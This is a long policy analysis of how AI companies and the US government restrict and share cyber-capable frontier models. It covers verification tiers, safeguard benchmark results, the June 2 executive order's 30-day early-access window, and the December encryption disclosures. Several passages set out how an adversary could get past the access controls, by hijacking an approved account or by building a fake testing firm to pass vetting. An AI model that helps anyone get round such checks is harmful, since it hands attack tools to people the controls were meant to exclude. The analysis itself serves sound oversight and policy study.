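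Account security matters more here than for an ordinary chatbot, because anyone who steals a login gets the owner's permissions. OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small physical devices used at login, on individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. Anthropic also limits API keys, the strings of characters that let software use a model. Even in its lowest tier, keys must expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Anthropic enforces some of its rules by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as background checks on staff in the higher tiers, it relies on the organization's word.

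Both companies also monitor what members do, which requires keeping records. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention, though it exempts some organizations, and has people review the sessions that its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support human review, so Anthropic currently limits the program there to exempt organizations. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an optional mode that checks risky actions before the model carries them out. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added closer monitoring and more frequent check-ins between the model and the company during high-risk work.

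Members get fewer filters in return for closer surveillance, as LeMagIT describes in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). In late October, OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Johnson reports that Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Members have reason to be concerned, because a bug hunter's session may describe an unpatched flaw, and monitoring gives someone else a copy of it.

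### Access through a vendor

Many defenders, such as small water utilities, could pass an identity check but have nobody who can use the model. OpenAI addresses this by giving access to security vendors and consultancies that already work for such organizations, including IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Under the arrangement in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the vendor keeps control of the model, agrees with the customer on which systems to test, and has its experts review the findings before anyone acts on them.

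Anthropic supports the same arrangement on safety grounds. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it says the riskiest behavior comes from users who can prompt a model directly, since they can try to steer it toward harm. A customer of a patching tool might receive only a list of suggested patches that Mythos 5 produces in the background, and would have no way to ask the model for an exploit.

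Anthropic's membership rules follow this reasoning. A member that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product. Its staff can run the model and deliver finished work, or it can sell a defensive product that does not let customers direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. These arrangements are probably the safest way to reach small organizations, but they help only those that can pay a vendor, and a compromised vendor could expose many customers at once.

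### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, the Cyber Verification Program loosened safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic reserved direct access to Mythos for Project Glasswing. On October 6, Anthropic merged the two programs, as Blanco (2026) explains in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, and every tier of the new program includes Mythos.

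| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, building exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
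| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Volunteer maintainers and independent bug hunters can now apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid account. Most power companies belong in this tier too, since running critical infrastructure alone does not qualify an organization for the highest tier. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

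The evidence Anthropic asks for in Red Team Access applications depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one public credential, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

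*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Without membership, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

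The safeguards can therefore treat the same request very differently depending on the account, as a tiered program requires. They also don't seem to hinder red teams on these tasks, since the 16 failures reflect the limits of the model. The 46 tasks blocked for Defense presumably involved the kind of attack reserved for higher tiers, and if so, blocking them was a success. But this result doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt work that Defense members are allowed to do, and Anthropic warns members to expect some interruptions of this kind.

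The test also didn't involve anyone lying. A thief who takes over a Red Team account gets the same access as its owner, who was never blocked on these tasks. A hostile state could set up a testing firm, hire two certified testers, find a real client and wait a year. Anthropic might well detect this, but the benchmark doesn't measure how likely that is. Monitoring might catch either intruder, but perhaps only after the model had written the exploit. To measure these risks, Anthropic would have to let testers apply under false pretenses and try to hijack approved accounts.

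Limiting access to a small group doesn't eliminate the risk of unauthorized access. *Openai daybreak security ai*, a repost of an article from The Verge, mentions that at least a few unauthorized parties got access to Mythos within weeks of its restricted launch. Wider programs have more accounts to steal and more applicants to judge, but they can give most members more limited access. If the safeguards hold up against deliberate attempts to get around them, someone who steals a Defense account gets far less help with an attack than someone who steals a Red Team account.

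### How far the two companies have converged

Anthropic began with a small group of users and has since widened access. Since August, ordinary enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, although they receive only the findings and suggested fixes. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering infrastructure operators on-site engineers as well as models. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits.

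OpenAI has moved the other way with its newest models. It wanted to release GPT-5.6 broadly but began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI also planned to give a group of testers Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities before Blue members got them, and it released GPT-6 Cyber in much the same way. Google's similar program, Fairwind, offers vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber safeguards, according to Shao.

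The two companies set the boundary between tiers in roughly the same place. Blue members could get answers to 2% of OpenAI's advanced requests, and Anthropic's safeguards let Defense members through on 4 of 50 tasks, though the tests differed. Both companies now give the public a restricted model, a large group of verified defenders more freedom, and a much smaller group the tools for attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about individuals. OpenAI accepts applications for Red from individuals as well as organizations, so a freelance researcher who builds exploits can apply for its most permissive model. At Anthropic, the same researcher can apply only for Defense Access, however good their record.

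## The case for letting government agencies see models first

OpenAI and Anthropic decide whom to protect without knowing most of what the US government knows about attackers. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile state is studying one brand of controller used in water plants. The agency may be unable to tell an AI company without exposing its source. If the agency has the model, it can use it to search the controller for flaws and quietly warn the manufacturer.

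*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, argues that the government should run its own access program alongside the companies' programs, partly because of this gap in knowledge. The memo adds that nobody else can secure the software the government owns. Project Glasswing's partners search commercial and open-source code, but no vendor or volunteer is responsible for software that an agency owns, so the agency has to find the flaws and write the patches.

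A government can also warn many operators at once and help them decide what to fix first. Hospitals and utilities have to keep their systems running continuously, and installing a patch can mean shutting something down. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want national laboratories, AI developers and operators to build tools that draw on threat intelligence and recommend other protections where patching isn't feasible, rather than have operators patch everything.

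The reasons given so far would justify giving agencies access even if they got it last. The case for giving them access first rests on timing and the risk of theft. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, and cite a UK government estimate that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. An agency that waits two months for a model could lose much of its head start. Because the risk of theft rises with each added user, it also makes sense to secure the most sensitive systems before more users get access.

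### A fast lane for selected teams

*America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), proposes a permanent way for selected federal teams to get new frontier models before release or soon after. FAI would start with vetted teams at agencies such as CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The starting group would also include the FBI's cyber units and the Department of Energy's laboratories.

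FAI opposes starting with the whole federal government because that would slow purchasing and make an unreleased model easier to steal. The teams' findings need protection too, since a list of unpatched flaws in federal systems would help an attacker choose targets. Some teams could use the model on the developer's servers, while those doing more sensitive work might need it on a classified network or on computers the government controls.

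The proposal's most useful part would let a team cleared to use one AI model move to its successor without repeating the authorization process. Federal agencies normally have to authorize software before they use it, which can take longer than the time between two model releases. Some agencies already have a faster method, called Continuous Authorization to Operate, in which they monitor a fast-changing program and keep its approval from one version to the next. FAI wants the same for AI.

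### What the June 2 order provides

The government adopted a weaker version of early access. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 that would have given agencies and infrastructure defenders up to 90 days with a model. The White House withdrew it hours before the signing, and Trump later said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

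The main clauses, from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), are these:

| Clause | Provision |
|---|---|
| 2(c) | CISA helps agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate" |
| 2(d) | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and prioritize patches |
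| 3(a) | Agencies develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director determines which models are covered frontier models |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners" |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government work together to select those partners |
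| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models |

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Anthropic had followed this sequence with Mythos Preview, agencies would have had the model for up to a month before Microsoft, Apple and the other partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic and the government would also have chosen those partners together, though the order has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

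Only cyber capabilities count toward the test for a covered frontier model. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from the think tank's researchers. One of them, Theo Bearman, wants the test to include biological, chemical and nuclear risks. O'Brien wants it to cover models that a company builds only for internal use. He expects companies to keep some of their strongest models in-house, and a process tied to release could miss them.

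The disclaimer in 3(c) makes the framework voluntary, but the government can still pressure developers in other ways. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that the disclaimer does not address export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came ten days after Trump signed the order. Developers would presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next model.

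### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

Some agencies had early access before the order existed. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios also reported, in *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not have the model, though Anthropic had briefed the agency.

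Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials discussed in June having CISA coordinate Mythos scans of federal networks. On June 17, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had gotten full access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House. CISA got access two months after Anthropic announced the model, and about when the company released Fable 5 to the public.

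CISA then seems to have started scanning the government's own code with Mythos. An anonymous source told CPO Magazine that a CISA team was doing so and had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, but gave no figure and didn't say how many had been fixed. Staffing may limit how fast the flaws get fixed. By May, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), although its acting director was planning to hire again.

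### Testing a model is different from defending with it

Government testers assess what a criminal could do with a model and whether the safeguards would prevent it. They can work in a sealed laboratory on practice targets, and their findings may change how the developer releases the model. Security teams, by contrast, use the model to find flaws in their own systems. They have to give the model access to private code, preferably with few safeguards restricting it, and their work is useful only if somebody then fixes the flaws.

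An agreement to test models doesn't by itself protect any federal network. In May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes them as a way for officials to understand the security implications of models before release. While the government was expanding its testing, CISA, its main civilian defender, still didn't have access to Mythos.

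Testing can still lead to defensive use. If testers find that a model is unusually good at breaking into one kind of system, they can warn the operators of such systems to prepare. The NSA is well placed to do this because it both tests models and warns operators. In August, its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and the agency took a key role in the voluntary testing program. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it could use the same models for attack.

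Clause 3(b)(ii) provides only for "access" and doesn't specify whether agencies will spend the 30 days testing the model or using it for defense. Bearman thinks they should do both, but he points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. Agencies would need separate teams for the two jobs, or one would leave too little time for the other.

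Reporting on the framework suggests that officials designed it mainly for testing. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. A nearly finished model is the right one to test, because its safeguards are in place. But defenders who wait for it lose time in which they could have used an earlier version to find flaws.

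The framework also excludes open models. That limits its value as an early warning, since those are the models attackers can use most freely.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. The order classifies the benchmark, which is reasonable, because a published benchmark would let a developer tune its model to score just under the threshold. But the order doesn't classify the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

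Even companies that attended the August briefing had trouble using the rules. They weren't allowed to scan or photograph the document, so they relied on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). In September, they still didn't know how to begin the process or who would review their models. One source said the definition of a covered frontier model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

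The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a group that had sued for them, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the records disclosed very little. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

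Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that a closed-door licensing regime could turn out more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. There is some evidence for this view. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models under an NSA review that was more thorough than the public knew. VandeHei called this "smart, proactive thinking".

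Secrecy weakens the case for giving government agencies access first, even for people who trust the NSA. A water utility can't prepare to become a trusted partner if it doesn't know how officials choose partners. Outsiders also can't tell whether agencies used their 30 days of early access to protect anything.

### Is 30 days long enough?

Thirty days is too short to repair much, since vendors have usually had 90 days to fix a single reported flaw. An agency that used a model to find a thousand flaws would fix few of them in that time.

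With a month of early access, an agency could scan its most important programs, rank the flaws and report the worst ones to vendors. It could also write interim instructions for operators who can't patch immediately, such as disconnecting a vulnerable device from the internet. After that month, the agency would still have a head start on the public, because trusted partners would get access next and the public later. If agencies had received Mythos Preview a month before Project Glasswing's partners, they would have had three months before the public release of Fable 5, compared with two for the partners.

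This reply works only for an agency that is ready on the first day. CISA took two months to get Mythos Preview, twice as long as the window the order now allows. With no trained staff or approved computers, an agency could spend all 30 days on setup. FAI's proposal for continuous authorization would probably help such an agency more than a return to 90 days, because the agency could do the setup before a new model arrived. FAI doubts that the 30-day framework amounts to lasting readiness, but it accepts that 30 days may be enough for some models and missions, and that continuous access to updated models would be enough for others.

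Agencies could also run out of money before they run out of time. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well, so that agencies don't use the most expensive one to defend every system.

### The December cryptography warnings

In December 2026, the public learned that AI companies had been telling the government for months about dangerous discoveries involving encryption, which protects online banking, private messages and government secrets. Much encryption depends on mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. RSA, a common method, is secure because it is hard to split a very large number into its prime factors. Someone who found a fast way to do this could read messages that their senders thought were secure.

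Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Both companies told the US government about the weaknesses soon after finding them, and discussed with officials how much to make public and at what point. VandeHei reports that in private conversations dating back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

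The companies didn't tell the public which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

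The government's main response was to tell people to switch to those standards. On December 2, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These systems already faced a January 1 deadline under NSA rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing that he couldn't fully describe. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. UK officials confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat.

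The messages were confusing. The NSA's notice described "a significant threat", while a statement the same day from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They can both be true. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, so a secret that has to last ten years may be in danger even if nobody can decrypt it today. But officials left readers to work this out while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

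Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had added to the confusion by announcing a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. According to the December 5 statement, the attack was unrelated to the weaknesses the companies had reported to the government.

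The episode supports telling the government first. The NSA could push the owners of the most sensitive systems to act, and lend its authority to a warning that gave attackers few clues. The episode also shows the value of preparation when a quick repair is impossible. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which called their own timetable aggressive, didn't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027.

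These discoveries are weaker evidence for giving agencies the models themselves. The companies made them with their own models and then reported them, so a rule requiring developers to report dangerous findings might have produced the same warning. Access would matter more if a developer tested carelessly or withheld its findings, or if officials needed the model to check the findings it reported.

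Officials may also have waited too long to urge the switch more strongly. Keeping the methods secret protected everyone, but the government could have done so in the summer without mentioning AI, because quantum computers were already a public reason to switch. How much harm the delay did depends on when the findings became convincing, which the companies won't disclose.

The NSA reportedly wanted to slow the research as well. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to stop and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says that it is unclear whether every company complied and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. On December 8, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI,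 according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

If there was a request for a pause, its merits depend on how close other researchers are to the same discoveries. A pause makes sense if China is most likely to get the discoveries by theft. If Chinese researchers are about to find the weaknesses on their own, a pause would mainly leave American defenders knowing less. Anthropic and OpenAI lean toward the second view. They announced no pause in their statement and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

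## The case for equipping public institutions with frontier AI

Advanced AI will also change the work of public institutions outside security. A financial regulator may have to watch markets in which AI systems do most of the trading, and a legislature may have to write rules for products that change every few months. Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025) argues that public bodies need to use advanced AI themselves to respond to its dangers and oversee the companies that build it.

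Beyond early access, she wants government staff to have the best AI assistants and agencies to rebuild some of their work around AI. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission could scan for early signs of market manipulation, and the office that enforces export controls could monitor compliance automatically. An agency that hadn't prepared for this kind of work would gain little from getting a model a month before everyone else.

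### The argument and its premises

The case depends on five claims:

1. Advanced AI will create serious problems faster than governments normally act.
2. Public bodies that use AI well will handle those problems better.
3. Public bodies are adopting AI more slowly than private companies, and the gap will widen.
4. Learning to use AI takes a long time, so a government that waits for a crisis will have to do without it or adopt it in a rush.
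5. Democratic institutions, and not just AI companies, should steer the arrival of advanced AI.

The claim about democratic institutions is a value judgment. The other four are empirical, though they are partly forecasts.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect problems to arrive quickly. AI systems can help build better AI systems, which can help build better ones still. He calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop, and fears that it could produce systems nobody can control. He wants people to strengthen a second loop, in which they improve their defenses with AI that is still safe, so that they can safely use more capable AI. If AI speeds up only the first loop, he thinks disaster is likely unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

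The second loop improves methods for making AI safe, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to slow development when necessary. Carlsmith focuses mostly on automating alignment research, which AI companies can do without government involvement. But public bodies do much of the work of judging risks and enforcing limits. Without AI, their staff will have to oversee a process that AI has accelerated.

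Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot" when AI is capable enough to improve these defenses greatly but can't yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure that it will occur, or that it would last long. If it is short, an agency that takes a year to approve a model could miss it.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Vaintrob wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies Bostrom's advice about speeding up protective technologies to AI tools. Getting a tool a few months sooner could matter a great deal if it then arrives before the danger it counters. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, is much more useful before AI can help someone design a pandemic virus than after. Sometimes the main obstacle is that an institution isn't ready to use the tool, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest preparing important institutions in advance.

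A constant delay in getting new models leaves an agency further behind when AI progress speeds up. If AI capability doubles every four months, as the UK government estimates it does in cybersecurity, an agency that is always four months behind has models half as capable as the best ones. If capability starts doubling every two months, the same delay leaves the agency with models a quarter as capable.

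Vaintrob's evidence that government is behind on AI dates from early 2025 or before. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, leaving few for civilian agencies. She blames scarce technical staff, outdated computer systems, slow purchasing and little reward for officials who try something new.

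Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since broadened and accelerated, though a handful of large agencies still accounted for most AI use. By September 2026, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, so we can no longer assume that government lacks the tools. But employees with accounts may use them only to draft emails, while their agency works as it did before. Job listings and account counts also don't measure the gap that matters most for oversight, which is between government and the AI companies that use their own models before anyone else can.

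Vaintrob's warning about a late rush is plausible because, after a crisis, agencies would have less time for testing and might have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power. As a backup, she suggests building tools outside government and preparing teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency. One reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* replied on LessWrong, a discussion site, that agencies would still need to approve the tools, buy them and train staff, which might take as long as building their own. This objection weakens her backup plan but supports her main advice to start early.

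### What the government versions are

AI companies sell government versions of their models, which differ from the public versions mainly in where they run and who has checked their security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security rules for cloud services that agencies use. Its three levels, Low, Moderate and High, depend on how much harm a breach could do. The Defense Department has its own scale, on which Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers some of its most sensitive unclassified information.

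OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, an agency installs it in its own Microsoft Azure cloud, which gives the agency more control over security but makes it responsible for running the software. OpenAI now also offers a FedRAMP version of ChatGPT Enterprise that it runs itself, which suits agencies with fewer technical staff. OpenAI still lists both, along with models that agencies can use through Amazon's government cloud, AWS GovCloud. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude for Government.

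| Version | Who runs it | Security level | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency, in its own Azure cloud | Up to FedRAMP High and IL5, depending on the setup | The agency has to maintain it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise for FedRAMP | OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate | The web version has only the basic chat mode |
| OpenAI models in AWS GovCloud | Amazon | FedRAMP High and IL5 | Covers the coding tool Codex and the API, which connects models to other software |
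| Claude for Government | Anthropic | FedRAMP High | No web or mobile version |

Some of the missing features could matter to defenders. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, web search in this version uses stored copies of pages, so a security team looking up a flaw disclosed that morning might find nothing. The version includes the Daybreak cybersecurity models that OpenAI offers through its ordinary API, but not its specialized life science models, so a public health agency that needs those would have to get them another way.

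None of the security levels in the table covers classified material. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models for such material, and trained them to refuse less often when working with it. Anthropic also relaxed some usage rules so that selected agencies could analyze foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on designing weapons and running disinformation campaigns. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov under its ordinary usage policies.

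Anthropic was still expanding its classified offering in September 2026, despite its court fight with the Pentagon over usage restrictions. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026), Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said Mythos and Opus would be available "on the high side", meaning on classified systems.

### From one dollar to paying by use

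For a year, price was hardly an obstacle. In April 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, started a program called OneGov. Through it, OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Anthropic also had a $1 offer, which was open to Congress and the courts as well as to agencies, according to *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*.

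Discounted pay-per-use pricing has replaced two of these three deals. OpenAI's new agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, has no license fee and halves the price of usage (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Anthropic agreed in October to a 40% discount with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google's $0.47 deal expired in November, and the company extended its agreement again (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

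OpenAI's agreement also helps the small public bodies that early access tends to miss. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI offers the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, and promises to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. A town's IT department can therefore get access without showing that it is important or technically advanced. It still needs someone who can use the model, though OpenAI promises training.

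### How long agencies wait for a new model

Agencies have usually received models through government products at the same time as the public or later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached different parts of government at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Who got GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Late June | About 20 vetted partners, during government testing |
| July 9 | The public |
| July 10 | Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise |
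| Late July | All staff at the Department of Health and Human Services |
| August 24 | Customers of AWS GovCloud (Terra and Luna) |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that ChatGPT Enterprise customers would wait one day for GPT-5.6 (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The wait could be this short because FedRAMP authorizes a cloud service rather than each model in it. OpenAI had received Moderate authorization in April through FedRAMP 20x, a newer process that relies more on automated security checks (OpenAI, 2026), so it could add GPT-5.6 to a service that was already approved. Each agency still decides whether its staff may use the service, so a model available to government may not be available to a particular office.

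Agencies that needed the higher security levels waited longer. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) came 46 days after the public release and didn't include Sol, the most capable of the three models. An agency with especially sensitive data could have been using a weaker model than a member of the public with a ChatGPT account.

This delay is avoidable. AWS (2026) offered Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud on September 1, around the time Anthropic released it to the public, and by September 9 it was also in Claude for Government. Tools built around the models can take much longer to reach agencies. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been on general sale for more than a year when *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) announced a test version for agencies.

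In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was coming to the military's own platform, which has 3 million military and civilian users. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that it was due the following month, about five months after the announcement.

At best, this route gives agencies a model on roughly the same day as everyone else. To get one earlier, they need the 30-day government window or a place in a restricted program.

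### What AI has done for public offices

OpenAI reports large time savings among its government customers. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reviews of public health research used to take days or months. Most now produce a first report in under 30 minutes, and 92% of participating experts said they were more productive. Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time to digitize a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes. North Carolina's treasury used ChatGPT to identify millions of dollars in unclaimed property that might belong to residents.

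These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, the supplier, which doesn't describe a comparison group or give error rates. A literature review that takes 30 minutes to write may take much longer to check. The CDC figure also relies on participants' own reports of their productivity, which can differ from how much they got done.

GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, including $1.4 billion from AI tools. The figure presumably measures discounts. If so, it shows that agencies paid less than the normal price, but not that the tools improved their work.

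Two British trials from late 2024 show how much the measurement method can matter. In the larger one, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office software. After three months, participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial of the same product over the same period, with 1,000 licenses. It surveyed users and compared them with non-users on set tasks. Copilot users summarized reports faster and better. They made slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, although it had not designed the trial mainly to measure that.

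Both trials are out of date, since current models are far better at data analysis than the ones Copilot used in 2024. The distinction between saving time and getting more done still matters. If an official saves 26 minutes on emails and spends them on unnecessary work, the public gains nothing. An agency could find out whether a new model helps it get more done by giving the model to randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of other teams, counting both the cases they close and the decisions they later have to reverse.

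Even good results of this kind would only partly support the argument for adoption, which depends on AI helping governments understand and respond to fast-moving dangers. Handling tax forms faster is weak evidence that AI can do this.

### Errors and dependence on suppliers

The main objection to rapid adoption is that agencies will put AI in charge of tasks it does badly and then become dependent on it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob agrees that hasty adoption could backfire, for example if agencies accept a less reliable process because it is cheaper, or if automated military systems escalate a conflict. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum still thought she had said too little about the risks of her proposals, including government dependence on AI.

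Security accreditation doesn't address model errors, because FedRAMP checks how a company protects a cloud service, not whether the model gives good advice or stays within its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and federal staff could use it within weeks. In July, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman criticized AI developers that were careless about security while testing models. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," he said, according to Nextgov/FCW. But OpenAI's authorization remained in place.

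Dependence is already a practical concern. An agency that built its work around ChatGPT at $1 a year now has to pay for what it uses or change its work again. A greater risk is that a model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did under the June export controls. An office whose staff no longer knew how to do their work without the model would have had to stop that work.

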